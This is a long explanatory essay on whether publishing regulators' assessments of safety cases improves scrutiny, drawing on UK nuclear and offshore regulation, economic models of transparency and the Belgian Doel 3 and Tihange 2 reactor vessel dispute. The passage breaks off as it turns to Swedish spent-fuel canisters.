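# Whether publishing safety case assessments improves regulatory scrutiny

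## What is a safety case assessment, and what does publishing it involve?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The system might be a reactor, an oil platform or a dock where nuclear submarines are maintained. The company that runs the system writes the case, and in some industries it may start or continue work only after a regulator has examined and accepted the case. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace risk, calls this a permissioning regime. HSE's *Permissioning and licensing* lists three forms of permission: a consent, a licence, or acceptance of a safety case.

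A safety case assessment is the regulator's own evaluation of the case, including its findings, reasons and any conditions. Regulators differ on whether people outside should be able to read it. Supporters of publication expect outside criticism to make the regulator more careful with the next case, while sceptics expect the regulator to write more guardedly and companies to tell it less.

A regulator's assessment matters because errors in a safety case can otherwise go unnoticed. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, crashed in Afghanistan. The air force had a safety case for the Nimrod, but the document did not cover the hazards that led to the crash. In *Explaining “Safety Case”*, Hopkins (2012), an emeritus professor at the Australian National University, notes that the air force never submitted the case to an external regulator. Officials approved it at an internal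 "customer acceptance conference", and nobody noticed its errors. Hopkins concludes that a safety case regime will almost certainly fail without a competent regulator to examine the cases, and that acceptance can otherwise become a rubber stamp.

### From submission to permission

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses Britain's nuclear sites, publishes its instructions to its own inspectors, so outsiders can follow its procedure. The company that holds the site licence (the licensee) starts the procedure by asking for permission to build, modify, restart or dismantle a facility, and supports the request with a safety case. *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022) divides a case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. For example, a licensee might claim that a cooling pump will start when operators need it, with test records as evidence and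 an argument for why those tests cover the conditions of a real accident. Under ONR's *Safety cases*, another guide for inspectors, the licensee is the owner and main user of the safety case, which should first serve the staff who need it to run the plant safely.

ONR wants the case only after the licensee's own committees have approved it. ONR's *Regulatory Permissioning* (2023) then sets out six stages. The first is to establish whether ONR needs to make a decision. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) allows inspectors to take a submission "for information only", in which case the licensee goes ahead under its own arrangements. Otherwise, a lead inspector plans the work in proportion to the hazard, the novelty of the proposal and the licensee's record, and asks specialists for advice. ONR typically tells licensees to allow three months.

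Dallas, a principal inspector at ONR, thinks it is seldom possible or necessary for the specialists to assess a whole submission. Inspectors instead look broadly at the top-level claims, then spend most of their effort where a weakness would matter most or where the licensee is doing something new or uncertain. In one technique, the "deep thin slice", the inspector picks a narrow topic and follows it through several layers of references to the underlying calculation or test. An inspector short of time may take fewer samples but should not make any of them shallower. Before reading much of the case, the inspector should also work out independently what a good one would contain, because the most serious faults are often omissions, and a reader who simply follows the licensee's text has nothing to alert them to what is missing.

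The inspector then questions the licensee, who may answer in writing or in a meeting. Dallas is wary of spoken answers. The inspector must insist on evidence for a spoken assurance about something central to the case, but can accept one on a lesser point if the record names the person who gave it. Inspectors can also return a poor submission immediately, and Dallas tells them not to be "unduly reticent" about rejecting one.

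At the end, the inspector rates the submission green, amber or red. Green means that the licensee has generally met good practice, and the inspector recommends permission. Amber means that there is a significant shortfall, and ONR considers withholding permission. If the rating is red, ONR withholds permission and, if the plant is already running based on the case, directs the licensee to shut it down.

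The lead inspector gathers the advice into a project assessment report that ends in a recommendation, and someone more senior decides. For a new nuclear site, the report goes to the Chief Nuclear Inspector, as ONR explains in its guidance on licence applications. In exceptional cases, ONR also asks two or more consultees for written views on the proposed decision, which they give without conferring, usually within five working days. ONR lists four circumstances that can justify this, including when the decision is likely to attract external scrutiny or media coverage. ONR therefore already provides for extra checking of decisions that it expects outsiders to notice.

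ONR often attaches conditions when it gives permission. It can set a hold point, a stage in a project that the licensee may not pass until ONR releases it. It can also agree at once and track what remains to be fixed. ONR (2025) took the second approach at Devonport, the naval dockyard in Plymouth, where the operator wanted to dock Astute-class nuclear submarines for maintenance. The inspector found no safety shortfall that would prevent agreement, and recommended that ONR agree and track the specialists' outstanding points as formal regulatory issues until the operator had dealt with them.

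### Safety case, assessment and decision notice

Debates about openness tend to confuse three documents. The licensee writes the safety case. The regulator writes the assessment, then issues a decision notice, which is usually brief and carries the legal or administrative force. ONR calls its notices licence instruments. In a report to the community around the Dounreay site in Scotland, ONR (2026) describes them as documents that permit an activity or require some action, and refers readers to its website for the underlying reports.

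A small example shows how different the three can be. In September 2025 the company building the Hinkley Point C power station asked ONR to approve revised terms of reference for its nuclear safety committee, which advises it on safety. Although the request concerned only committee paperwork, it went through the normal process. In ONR's *Approvals of (i) Nuclear Safety Committee Terms of Reference* (2026), the inspector compares the changes with ONR's guidance and judges them minor. The inspector also notes that the company had given its chief executive an out-of-date job title and had left an asterisk in the text after deleting the footnote. The report recommends that a director sign licence instruments 530 and 531.

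Anyone can read that reasoning, but the company's request, its marked-up draft and its committee's minutes appear only in the list of references, with ONR's internal file numbers. Readers can therefore learn why ONR was satisfied but cannot check its judgement against the text it assessed. That hardly matters here, but it would matter a lot with a reactor's fault analysis. An outside engineer could test the regulator's logic but would have to trust its description of the design.

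Developers can also publish their own submissions, as the promoters of the UK HPR1000 reactor design did during Britain's assessment of it, when they put documents online and invited comments. One of these, the *Pre-Construction Environmental Report V0*, is an environmental document, not the safety case. For offshore installations, HSE and a government environmental regulator jointly assess safety cases as the Offshore Major Accident Regulator, and HSE's *Safety Cases* links to the principles they apply. HSE also publishes blank assessment forms in its *Safety Case Topic Specialist Assessment Templates and Guidance*, but the completed forms are not similarly public. The Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Competent Authority Portal (‘CAP’) Industry User Guidance for Safety Cases* (2025) describes an online portal for registered users, where companies submit their cases, respond to assessors'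 questions and receive the decision.

When a campaigner calls for "the safety case" to be published and a regulator replies that its reports are already on its website, both may be right because they mean different documents.

### The forms that publication can take

A regulator that decides to publish its assessments must still decide, among other things, how much of each one to release. When ONR licensed Sizewell C, a planned power station in Suffolk, it published the full project assessment report. For Holtec's SMR-300, a small reactor design, the Environment Agency published a shorter document written for the public, *GDA Step 2 of the Holtec International SMR-300* (2026). Even a full project assessment report may not include everything, because it draws together advice from specialists who may have recorded their detailed findings in separate reports.

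What outside readers can influence depends on when an assessment is published. ONR published the Sizewell C report on the day it announced the licence, so criticism could affect only later decisions. The Holtec summary came out at an interim step, with further stages of regulation to come. The UK HPR1000 promoters invited comments before the regulators had finished their work. A regulator could go further and publish its draft assessment for comment. This would give critics the best chance of changing the outcome, but it would also create the most work for the regulator.

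A published assessment may not name the inspector who wrote it. The Hinkley Point C inspector writes in the first person ("I am satisfied"), but readers outside ONR cannot tell who the inspector is. ONR does name the author of its guide to assessment. ONR's *Project Assessment Report request* (2025) records that when a member of the public asked for one assessment report under freedom of information law, ONR released it without names, job titles or contact details. Whether publishing an assessment puts the inspector's professional reputation at stake depends largely on whether ONR names them.

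Redaction, the removal of sensitive passages before release, ranges from a few blacked-out lines to most of a document. ONR's *Policy for openness and transparency* (2023) sets out a "presumption of disclosure" and lists grounds for withholding information, including the risk of helping terrorists, commercial sensitivity, personal data, and harm to enforcement action. It also matters who decides what to remove. The UK HPR1000 promoters decided for themselves, under guidance accompanying the design assessment. At Redcliffe Bay, an onshore fuel depot, HSE chose what to withhold from the safety report (the onshore equivalent of a safety case). A member of the public complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces Britain's disclosure laws. In ICO's *Health and Safety Executive* (2020), the Commissioner rejected the complaint about the passages withheld on security grounds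 but found that HSE had broken other rules in handling the request.

The last choice is who may read the result. The document can be posted on a website, given to anyone who asks, or shown only to selected reviewers who accept conditions (controlled disclosure). Access on request can be limited in practice. Someone who asked HSE about the safety case for Total's Elgin gas platform in the North Sea obtained "various information", according to ICO's *Health and Safety Executive (Decision Notice)* (2013). But Baker reports in *UK safety regulator responds in full to fewer than a quarter of FOI requests* that HSE answered only 24% of 470 information requests in full in the second quarter of 2025, against 49% three years earlier, and withheld everything in 40% of cases. These figures cover all kinds of requests, so the rate for safety cases could differ.

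Practice varies across this range. Britain's nuclear regulator routinely publishes its assessments but leaves publication of the safety cases to the licensees. British offshore safety cases are confidential by default, which critics call unaccountable, and the public does not routinely see the assessments either. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors on a docket, a public file containing the company's application, the agency's written questions and its safety evaluation, except for material the agency withholds as proprietary or security-sensitive.

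### What counts as scrutiny

Scrutiny here means how thoroughly a regulator tests a safety case and how readily it acts on what it finds. Both matter because an inspector may find a dozen faults and still approve the case, or may impose heavy conditions after a superficial reading.

Nobody can observe thoroughness directly, so anyone assessing whether publication improves it has to rely on signs that can all mislead: the defects the regulator finds, the questions it asks, the conditions it imposes, how often it refuses, and how long it takes to act.

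The number of defects found in a safety case depends on the quality of the case as well as on who reads it. For example, Dallas tells ONR inspectors to rate a submission as it first arrived and to ignore improvements that ONR later secured. A run of green ratings may therefore reflect competent licensees or inspectors who did not look closely enough. ONR is also revising the Safety Assessment Principles against which it judges cases, and 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* gives December 2026 as the expected date of the final version. Counts from before and after the change will not be strictly comparable.

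Assessors' questions are also hard to count. In the first years of the British offshore regime, assessors put their queries in writing, producing what Oil & Gas Journal's *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* calls "a plethora of paperwork". They then began raising key issues first by telephone, letter or meeting, and sent formal notes only about those that remained unresolved. This change would have reduced the number of formal notes even if assessors were asking more questions.

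Outsiders probably find refusals the most persuasive sign of scrutiny, but refusals may be the least informative sign when a regulator does its work early. ONR's inspectors meet licensees before a submission arrives and can warn them off a weak proposal, which then never appears in the figures as a refusal. ONR cautions that engaging too early or too often can affect its independence. Conditions are also ambiguous. The follow-up list at Devonport is not enough to show whether the regulator was demanding or preferred agreeing to refusing.

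Hinkley Point C's request is dated 22 September 2025 and ONR's report June 2026, roughly nine months for changes that both the company and the inspector called minor. Perhaps the inspector was being careful, but a queue seems more likely. Under the Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Framework Diagram*, the assessment manager considers a later decision date when a company answers a question late or inadequately, so a slow decision there can result from persistent questioning. Time is more informative after the regulator has found a serious fault, because how long it then takes to act is a fair measure of how readily it acts.

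## How could publication change a regulator's work?

Publishing an assessment affects scrutiny only if it changes how people behave. Outsiders might read the report and find mistakes, and assessors who expect outside readers might take more care. But assessors might also make more cautious judgements or write more guardedly, and licensees might tell the regulator less. Each of these effects requires several conditions to hold.

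### How publication might help

The more obvious benefit is technical criticism from people who work for neither the licensee nor the regulator. This works only if the published report contains enough detail to expose a mistake, somebody with the right expertise reads it and cares enough to write in, and the regulator takes the criticism seriously while it can still change something. ONR's Sizewell C report came out too late for critics to change the licence, and its Hinkley Point C report left out the text a critic would need.

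An assessor may also take more care when a report will be published, even if nobody ends up reading it. The assessor only has to believe that a competent reader might spot a mistake, and mind being found wrong. Even an unnamed inspector may mind, because managers and colleagues know who wrote the report and the regulator has a reputation to protect.

However, a report shows which standards the inspector applied and which documents the inspector cited, but much less about how hard the inspector looked for things the licensee had left out, which is where Dallas expects the most serious faults. An inspector with limited time might therefore do more of the work that readers can see and less of the rest. Economic theory does not settle whether total effort rises. In the model in *Transparency, Career Concerns, and Incentives for Acquiring Expertise* (Bar-Isaac, 2012), experts whose choices are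 public lean towards particular kinds of project, which can either strengthen or weaken their incentive to find out which project is best.

### How publication might do harm

Publication could do harm by making assessors conform. An assessor who doubts a design that everyone else expects to pass may keep quiet because a lone objection looks like incompetence. This would happen only if readers judge assessors by whether their verdicts seem surprising, and assessors care about that judgement.

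Publication could also make inspectors write more guardedly. In a 1974 case about President Nixon's tapes, the US Supreme Court reasoned that people who expect publicity "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". Guarded writing damages scrutiny only if the regulator relies on the same document for its own thinking or memory. An inspector who writes a bland public report can still give colleagues a blunt internal note. But if the public report is the only record, an inspector who picks up the file five years later will have only the bland wording.

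The third possible harm is that licensees tell the regulator less. Regulators depend heavily on what companies tell them, because a company knows its own plant better than any inspector. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a study by an expert committee of the US National Academies, reports that offshore regulators in Britain and Norway strongly believe their regimes need considerable collaboration and trust between regulator, industry and workforce. The committee warned that the approach might transfer poorly to the United States, where transparency rules limit private dialogue between federal regulators and companies. Publication would have this effect only if the company expects its disclosures to reach the public, is free to withhold them, and holds information that the regulator cannot get another way. A company is less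 free to withhold information when it has to answer a formal question than when it is deciding whether to volunteer a doubt.

### Prat's two kinds of transparency

Conformity has the most exact theory behind it. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) studies an expert who wants to seem capable and a principal who relies on the expert's decision. The principal might learn what the expert did (the action) or how it turned out (the consequence). An investor, for example, may see a fund's annual return without seeing which shares the manager bought.

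Bengt Holmström had already shown that extra information about an employee never hurts the employer when the problem is getting the employee to work hard. Prat shows that it can hurt when the problem is getting an expert to use private judgement.

His simplest example has two equally likely states of the world, A and B. Half of experts are able and half are not. The less able ones always guess. The able ones always recognise A, but they also guess when the truth is B. Suppose the principal sees both the report and the truth, and believes that experts report honestly. If the truth is A, the principal thinks an expert who reported A has a two-thirds chance of being able, and one who reported B has none. If the truth is B, the principal still puts the chance at one half, whatever the expert reported. Reporting A can help an expert's reputation and never harms it, so every expert reports A, including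 those whose evidence pointed to B. The principal therefore makes the right decision half the time.

If the principal sees only whether the decision turned out well, experts do best by trying to be right, so they follow their own evidence. The principal then gets the right decision five times in eight. The principal also learns more about who is able than when everyone reports A, because identical reports reveal nothing about ability.

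Whether experts conform in this model depends on how much better one report makes them look than the other. In the same example, if able experts could also recognise B at least three times in four, experts would report honestly even with the principal watching.

Prat then considers a principal who cannot always observe the consequence. Experts who conform are counting on nobody finding out they were wrong, so revealing actions is less safe when consequences are observed less often. He thinks this helps to explain why all of the 30 or so countries with open government codes allow some secrecy while a decision is in progress. Sweden, which has the oldest such law, gives citizens no right to information about a decision until the government has implemented it.

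Safety regulation fits the model uncomfortably well. The regulator's action is visible because everyone can see whether the plant is running, but the consequence may stay hidden for decades. An unsound design can operate for its whole life without meeting the conditions that would expose the fault, and if the regulator refuses a design, nobody finds out whether it was sound. Publishing the assessment lets the public see the regulator's reasoning as well. Whether that helps depends on whether readers can use the reasoning to judge if the verdict was right, without waiting for an accident.

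The evidence Prat cites is a little discouraging about whether giving reasons improves decisions. A 1992 study by Josef Lakonishok and colleagues suggested that American pension funds earned less on shares than mutual funds did, even though professional staff monitored the pension funds closely and had managers explain their strategies. Mutual fund investors mostly looked at returns. Prat says only that this is consistent with his theory, and the two kinds of fund differ in other ways. Still, explaining their strategies did not obviously improve the pension fund managers' decisions.

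### A worked example

This example is in the spirit of Prat but is not his, and its numbers are invented. Suppose 90% of designs are sound. Half of assessors are able and always right. The other half are unsure and right 60% of the time, whether or not the design is sound. Assessors know which kind they are, but readers do not.

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 able assessors and 1,000 unsure ones each examine one design and report honestly. The able assessors call 100 designs unsound, all correctly. The unsure ones catch 60 of their 100 unsound designs but also condemn 360 of their 900 sound ones. Able assessors therefore give only 100 of the 520 "unsound" verdicts. A reader who sees only an "unsound" verdict, and assumes it is honest, should lower the probability that the assessor is able from 0.50 to 0.19. A "sound" verdict raises it to 0.61.

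Suppose that published reasons let readers work out whether the verdict was right. The able assessors make 1,000 correct verdicts and the unsure ones make 600, so after a correct verdict of either kind, the chance that the assessor is able rises to 0.625. Only unsure assessors are wrong, so a wrong verdict reduces that chance to 0.

| What readers learn | What the assessor did | Chance, to readers, that the assessor is able |
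|---|---|---|
| The verdict only | Said "sound" | 0.61 |
| The verdict only | Said "unsound" | 0.19 |
| The verdict and whether it was right | Was right | 0.625 |
| The verdict and whether it was right | Was wrong | 0 |

If readers see only the verdict, an able assessor who has found a fatal flaw and cares only about reputation will approve the design, because reporting the flaw would greatly damage that reputation. If readers can check the verdict, the assessor will dissent, because reporting the flaw earns 0.625 in reputation and hiding it earns nothing.

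An unsure assessor whose evidence points to "unsound" is in a different position. Only 60 of 420 such signals are correct, so the chance that the design is unsound is 14%. Dissenting earns an average of 0.09 and conforming earns 0.54, so the unsure assessor conforms whether or not readers can check. The assessor would still conform after readers realised this. Readers would then treat a correct "unsound" as proof of ability and a correct "sound" as no evidence either way, so the assessor would expect 0.14 from dissenting and 0.43 from conforming.

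The unsure assessor who conforms is probably right about any one design, but misses 60 unsound designs to avoid 360 false alarms. The regulator would want the assessor to raise the alarm if approving an unsound design does more than six times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, which is probably true for a reactor. *Costly transparency* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2012) shows that revealing consequences can make an expert's decisions worse when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, because it pushes experts towards whichever answer is most likely to be correct. Earlier work had found that revealing consequences could only improve decisions.

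Assessors in this example know their own ability, whereas the experts in Prat's model do not. He reports that his main results hold when experts do know it, though the pressure to conform is then weaker. Prat also assumes that following the expert's evidence is better than ignoring it, but here the average assessor is right 80% of the time and someone who approved everything would be right 90% of the time. The example also assumes that assessors care only about reputation. Real inspectors presumably also care whether the reactor is safe, which would make honest dissent more common in every row of the table.

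### When only the company complains

The expert in Prat's model worries about looking incompetent to a neutral observer. A regulator also faces companies, which have strong views about its decisions and are often the only ones who know when it has made a mistake. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models how this affects officials who are honest and public-spirited but dislike public criticism.

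In her model, a regulator must be tough or generous towards a company, for instance by cutting the prices an electricity firm may charge or leaving them alone. Toughness is right if the firm's costs are low and wrong if they are high. Before its costs are settled, the firm announces that it will "squawk", meaning publicise the truth, if the regulator is tough and say nothing if the regulator is generous. Once the costs are settled, only the firm knows them for certain. The regulator gets an imperfect indication of them, which is more accurate for an able regulator, and then decides.

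Able regulators are willing to be tough because it gives them a chance to prove themselves in public. Less able regulators know that their mistakes will be exposed only if they are tough. If they care enough about their reputation, they sometimes choose generosity even when their own evidence favours toughness. If they always did this, every tough decision would be a sign of ability, and they would want to be tough again. The firm therefore gets lenient treatment more often than it should, even without bribery.

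The bias Leaver found comes from exposing mistakes in only one direction, so the effect of publication may depend on which mistakes it reveals. The bias disappears if nobody learns whether decisions were right. It also disappears if everybody always learns this, because a less able regulator then has "no safe place to hide". If only generous mistakes came to light, regulators would become too tough. A safety regulator whose published assessments attract attention only from campaigners might therefore refuse more cases without examining any of them better.

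Publishing assessments of approved safety cases could expose mistakes in the company's favour, but only if someone other than the company can recognise them. This may be hard when the safety case stays confidential, because the company is still the only party outside the regulator that knows what the regulator missed. Leaver suggests supporting groups with opposing interests, such as consumers, and using independent public audits that report good decisions as well as mistakes.

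Leaver tested the model on American state commissions that regulated electricity companies in the 1980s. Commissioners with longer terms should worry less about their next job, and so should challenge companies more often when costs fall. If companies were instead buying favours, longer terms should make the arrangement easier and reduce the number of challenges. Leaver found that moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the chance of a formal price review by about 6 percentage points on average, and by about 12 points where companies' costs had fallen most. Household bills were about $20 a year lower with the longer term. She acknowledges that longer-serving commissioners may simply have learned the job, but notes that the frequency of reviews changed as soon as terms became shorter, before any experience could have been lost. This is reasonable evidence that regulators avoid complaints.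 It is not direct evidence about publication, which did not vary in her study, and a price review requires a much simpler judgement than assessing a reactor's fault analysis.

### Giving reasons or showing everything

In both models, transparency is a matter of what observers can learn, but a regulator has to decide which documents to release. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, distinguishes letting the public watch everything officials do, which he calls "fishbowl transparency", from having officials explain their decisions. In *The Transparency President* (2009), he writes that "good government actually requires certain limits" on fishbowl transparency. He was writing about President Obama's promises of open government, which he thought would raise expectations that no administration could or should meet.

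For a safety regulator, giving reasons would mean publishing a final assessment that sets out the evidence, the standards and why the inspector was satisfied. Fishbowl transparency would also mean publishing drafts, emails, notes of meetings with the licensee and records of disagreements between specialists. ONR's project assessment reports already come close to giving reasons without publishing these other records.

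Coglianese's distinction between reasoned and fishbowl transparency suggests that a regulator could publish its reasons and keep its deliberations private, which could get some of the benefits of publication while limiting the harms. An outside engineer could test the argument without seeing every email behind it, and inspectors could still speak freely to each other while making up their minds. But the official reasons may not be the real ones. An inspector can reach a conclusion under time pressure, or because a manager preferred it, and write a respectable justification afterwards, which only publishing the deliberations would reveal. Whether to publish the specialists' own reports is harder to decide, because they contain both technical reasoning that outsiders could usefully check and frank opinions that the specialists might soften for the public.

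### Why there is no direct test

The ideal study would compare the number of accidents under regulators that publish their assessments with the number under otherwise identical regulators that do not. Nobody appears to have done this, and it would be very difficult.

Accident records are a poor way to judge whether publication works, mainly because major accidents are rare. Suppose a regulator oversees 100 installations, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident every year, and that publication halves the risk. The chance of a decade with no major accident would be about 37% without publication and about 61% with it. A decade without one would therefore be weak evidence about whether publication had worked, even though halving the risk is a large effect. The Transportation Research Board committee warns that a long spell without an accident can persuade a regulator that its rules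 work when they do not, while a single disaster can discredit a good system. Its example is offshore drilling in the United States, where many observers thought regulation was working well until the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010. President Obama had said only weeks earlier that technology had made drilling significantly safer.

Counting near misses would provide more data, and the committee encourages regulators to do it, but cautions that near misses may not track the risk of a catastrophe closely enough to serve as a target. They would be a particularly awkward measure of publication's effect, because regulators rely on companies to report them. If publication made companies more secretive, they would report fewer near misses, and publication would look like a success.

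Comparing countries or industries is difficult for a different reason. Britain's nuclear regulator is more open than its offshore regulators, but reactors and oil platforms also differ in their technology, hazards and operators. The American nuclear regulator differs from both in its legal procedures as well as its openness. Regulators may also publish because they are already confident in their work. The committee notes that most offshore drilling contractors are international firms subject to several countries' rules, which makes it hard to tell which regulator's demands changed their behaviour.

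Comparing one regulator's work before and after it starts publishing would avoid some of these difficulties, but regulators often change several things at once, especially after an accident. A regulator could also choose at random which assessments to publish. However, a regulator that makes only a few large decisions a year would wait a long time for a result, and its inspectors might write every report as if the public would read it.

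Some of the evidence therefore comes from outside safety regulation, including committee transcripts, bank enforcement and trials of open peer review. How well it applies to safety regulators depends on how similar the work is. The closest settings are those in which an official judges a company's technical argument, can stop the company, and relies on it for much of the information. A journal reviewer, for example, examines a technical argument much as a nuclear inspector does, but cannot shut down a plant. It also matters whether publication reveals reasons or only a vote or a penalty, and how soon anyone learns whether the decision was right.

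## Do outside experts find what the regulator missed?

If publication improves scrutiny because outsiders spot mistakes, there should be cases where one of them found a fault in a published document and got the regulator to act. A few disputes have left enough of a record to check. The best documented began in 2012 in Belgium, where the regulator published both the company's safety cases and its own evaluations of them.

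### Flaws in two Belgian reactor vessels

In June 2012 engineers at Doel 3, a nuclear reactor near Antwerp, used ultrasound to look for cracks under the lining of its pressure vessel, the thick steel container around the reactor core. They found none, but they did find thousands of flaws deeper in the steel. In September an inspection of Tihange 2, near Huy, found similar flaws in smaller numbers. Electrabel, which ran both reactors, concluded that these were hydrogen flakes, small flat cracks that form when hydrogen collects in steel during manufacture. If so, the flaws were as old as the vessels and had probably not grown. Whether they had grown was crucial because a reactor's designers assume that the vessel will never break. *Quasi-laminar flaw indications* (2015), by the regulator's technical subsidiary, Bel V, allows no growth in service.

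The regulator, the Federal Agency for Nuclear Control (FANC), published a provisional evaluation in January 2013, before it had decided whether the reactors could restart. It set 16 requirements, 11 that Electrabel had to meet before a restart and five that it could meet later. Electrabel (2013) answered them in an addendum to the safety case, and FANC let both reactors restart in May 2013. Greens/EFA's *Flawed Reactor Pressure Vessels in Belgian Nuclear Plants Doel-3 and Tihange-2* (2013), a critique commissioned by a political group in the European Parliament, appeared on 10 January, too early to draw on any of this. Electrabel had by then announced its plan to restart but had not explained it in detail.

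FANC's judgement of May 2013 turned out to be shaky, but outside readers did not discover this. Radiation gradually makes vessel steel brittle by raising the temperature below which a crack can spread suddenly. Electrabel had added 50°C to its estimate of that temperature to allow for the flaws. In January FANC had noted that there was little experimental data on flaked steel, and even less on irradiated flaked steel, and had ordered tests. In May it accepted the 50°C allowance as conservative and let the reactors run while the radiation tests continued.

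FANC's *Flaw indications in the reactor pressure vessels* (2015) reports that tests in February 2014 suggested Electrabel's ultrasound had mischaracterised the flaws. In March, a sample of flaked steel from a rejected French steam generator became much more brittle under radiation than anyone had predicted. Electrabel shut both reactors early. FANC had required both tests. It had written in its January 2013 evaluation that the data were missing, so any reader could see the gap, but obtaining the data required a research reactor.

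### Invited and uninvited critics

Outsiders whom FANC had invited deserve some of the credit for those tests. The German environment ministry (BMUB, 2016) reports that FANC gave foreign regulators and specialists unpublished technical reports in January 2013, then turned their main questions into requirements for Electrabel. The specialists also doubted that the standard American method for assessing cracks would work for so many at once, and FANC took up that concern. Some wanted a separate test of the vessel's lining for cracks, but Electrabel did only a visual check.

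After the 2014 surprises, FANC convened a board of nine international experts. In November 2014 they told FANC that Electrabel's studies were not yet mature enough, and Electrabel had to supply more. By August 2015 eight of the nine had no major concerns about how Electrabel estimated the strength of the steel. The ninth thought the safety margins might be inadequate, and FANC's *Doel 3 and Tihange 2 issue International Review Board Final Report* (2015) includes that member's ten objections anonymously in an appendix. The member objected, for example, that the steel might be weaker where the flaws were densest and that Electrabel's stress calculations appeared to leave out stresses remaining from manufacture. Publishing the dissent gave outsiders a list of possible weaknesses from someone who had seen far more of the evidence than they had.

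FANC also commissioned Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, to check the safety cases. *ORNL Evaluation of Electrabel Safety Cases for Doel 3 / Tihange 2* reviews Electrabel's margins against cracking. The laboratory also made its own calculations with different software. FANC called the advice fully independent, though it noted in a footnote to its evaluation that Electrabel had hired the same laboratory for other calculations in 2012 and 2013.

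The most prominent uninvited challenge came in February 2015, while both reactors were shut. Walter Bogaerts of KU Leuven and Digby Macdonald of the University of California, Berkeley, argued publicly that the flakes might be growing. Corrosion and radiation acting on water both release hydrogen, some of which passes into the vessel wall. If this hydrogen collected in the flakes, its pressure could force them open.

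Electrabel had considered this in its 2012 safety case and rejected it. It estimated that the steel had absorbed well below 0.1 parts per million of hydrogen from the water. It also argued that hydrogen entering from the inside should produce the largest flaws near the inner surface, but the largest lay 40 to 60 millimetres deep. FANC had agreed, but the professors thought that neither the company nor the regulator had dealt with the question properly.

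FANC's *Doel 3 & Tihange 2 RPV issue* (2015) describes the response in unusual detail. FANC's scientific council discussed the claim within about two weeks and advised an investigation. FANC reconvened a group of four Belgian professors with no connection to either side and held two workshops where the critics could argue with the company and the regulator in person. The group also consulted three outside specialists, two of whom Bogaerts had recommended.

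In September 2015 the four professors concluded that hydrogen could not make the flakes grow at the normal operating temperature of about 300°C. But they also found that Electrabel had not calculated how much the pressure of the hydrogen would add to the stress on the worst flaws if the vessel cooled suddenly in an emergency. Electrabel had also explained its model too briefly for them to judge how cautious its assumptions were.

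Electrabel did the missing calculations in October. For a normal cooldown, it assumed a pressure of 100 bar inside a flake, although it expected about 1 bar or less, and found little effect. In an accident with a small coolant leak, the mechanical stress would peak after about 1,000 seconds, but the hydrogen pressure would take several days. Peter Scott, one of the specialists Bogaerts had recommended, thought Electrabel had been wrong to treat the sources of hydrogen separately, but agreed that the pressure was too low to matter.

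FANC rejected the hypothesis in November 2015 and authorised both reactors to restart. It also required Electrabel to inspect the vessels again after the next operating cycle and at least every three years after that, and noted that Bogaerts had recommended monitoring too. His influence on this requirement is hard to judge. FANC had already ordered one follow-up inspection in 2013, and it said it ordered more because the reactors had run too briefly between inspections to prove that the flaws were stable.

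The professors therefore made the regulator's work more thorough without changing its conclusion. Later inspections supported FANC's conclusion. *Belgian reactor vessels show no new inclusions* (World Nuclear News) reports that checks in late 2016 and spring 2017 found no change, and *Belgian Regulator Approves Restart After Latest RPV Checks* (Dalton, 2021) reports the same for Tihange 2. Electrabel carried out these inspections itself, but it had to use a procedure that an independent inspection body had reviewed. Engie Electrabel's *Hydrogen inclusions* states that no inspection before the reactors' permanent closure found any growth.

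### Challenge after the decision

Critics who wrote after November 2015 had less effect. In Greens/EFA's *Flawed Reactor Pressure Vessels in the Belgian NPPS* (2016), the materials scientist Ilse Tweer responds in detail to FANC's final evaluation. The study appeared about two months after FANC's decision, when the reactors were already running again. In the accompanying press release, Greens/EFA's *Belgian nuclear reactors* (2016), the group's co-president said the study showed that there was no evidence of how and when the cracks had appeared. FANC did not change its decision after the study or after a petition with half a million signatures. In The Brussels Times' *The safety of Tihange 2 and Doel 3 is guaranteed, FANC maintains*, a spokesman calls the meeting with the petitioners constructive and repeats that the reactors were safe.

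Germany's reactor safety commission, the RSK, which advises the German government, was more persistent. It worked from the safety cases and evaluations that FANC had published. The RSK's *Bewertung der Sicherheitsnachweise für die Reaktordruckbehälter der belgischen Kernkraftwerke Doel-3 / Tihange-2* (2018) records that the commission drew up 15 questions in December 2015 and received written answers by February. In April 2016 the commission reported that it had found no concrete sign that the safety margins had been used up, but could not confirm that they were intact. Germany's environment minister asked Belgium to shut the reactors until the questions were settled, and FANC declined.

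FANC nevertheless continued the exchange. It asked RSK to specify its open points, replied in writing that September, and met RSK again in February 2018, when the Belgian side presented further arguments and calculations. RSK eventually accepted most of the Belgian case, though it still wanted experiments to confirm parts of it. It also observed that nobody had explained why the steam generator steel was so brittle, and that the original 50°C allowance did not cover this brittleness at high radiation doses. By then Electrabel was using about 85°C as a precaution. The exchange probably improved the technical argument, but the reactors ran for most of the two and a half years it lasted.

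Some later critics lacked the data to settle their own claims. Stop Tihange Nederland (2020), a campaign group, took a published report of the 2019 inspection at Doel 3 as evidence that the flaws had grown, and argued that the reactor had to close. But changes in inspection methods can make flaws appear to grow. Between 2012 and 2014, the number and average size of the reported flaws both rose sharply, mainly because Electrabel had lowered its detection threshold and used a more sensitive probe. To check for real growth, the company reprocessed the raw signals from both years with matching settings, which a reader who has only the published totals cannot do.

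### Copper canisters in Sweden

Critics in Sweden had more time. SKB, a company owned by the nuclear operators, wants to bury the country's spent fuel about 500 metres down in the bedrock at Forsmark, in copper canisters packed in clay. It applied in 2011, and its application was public. The safety argument depended heavily on copper corroding extremely slowly once the oxygen in the groundwater had run out.

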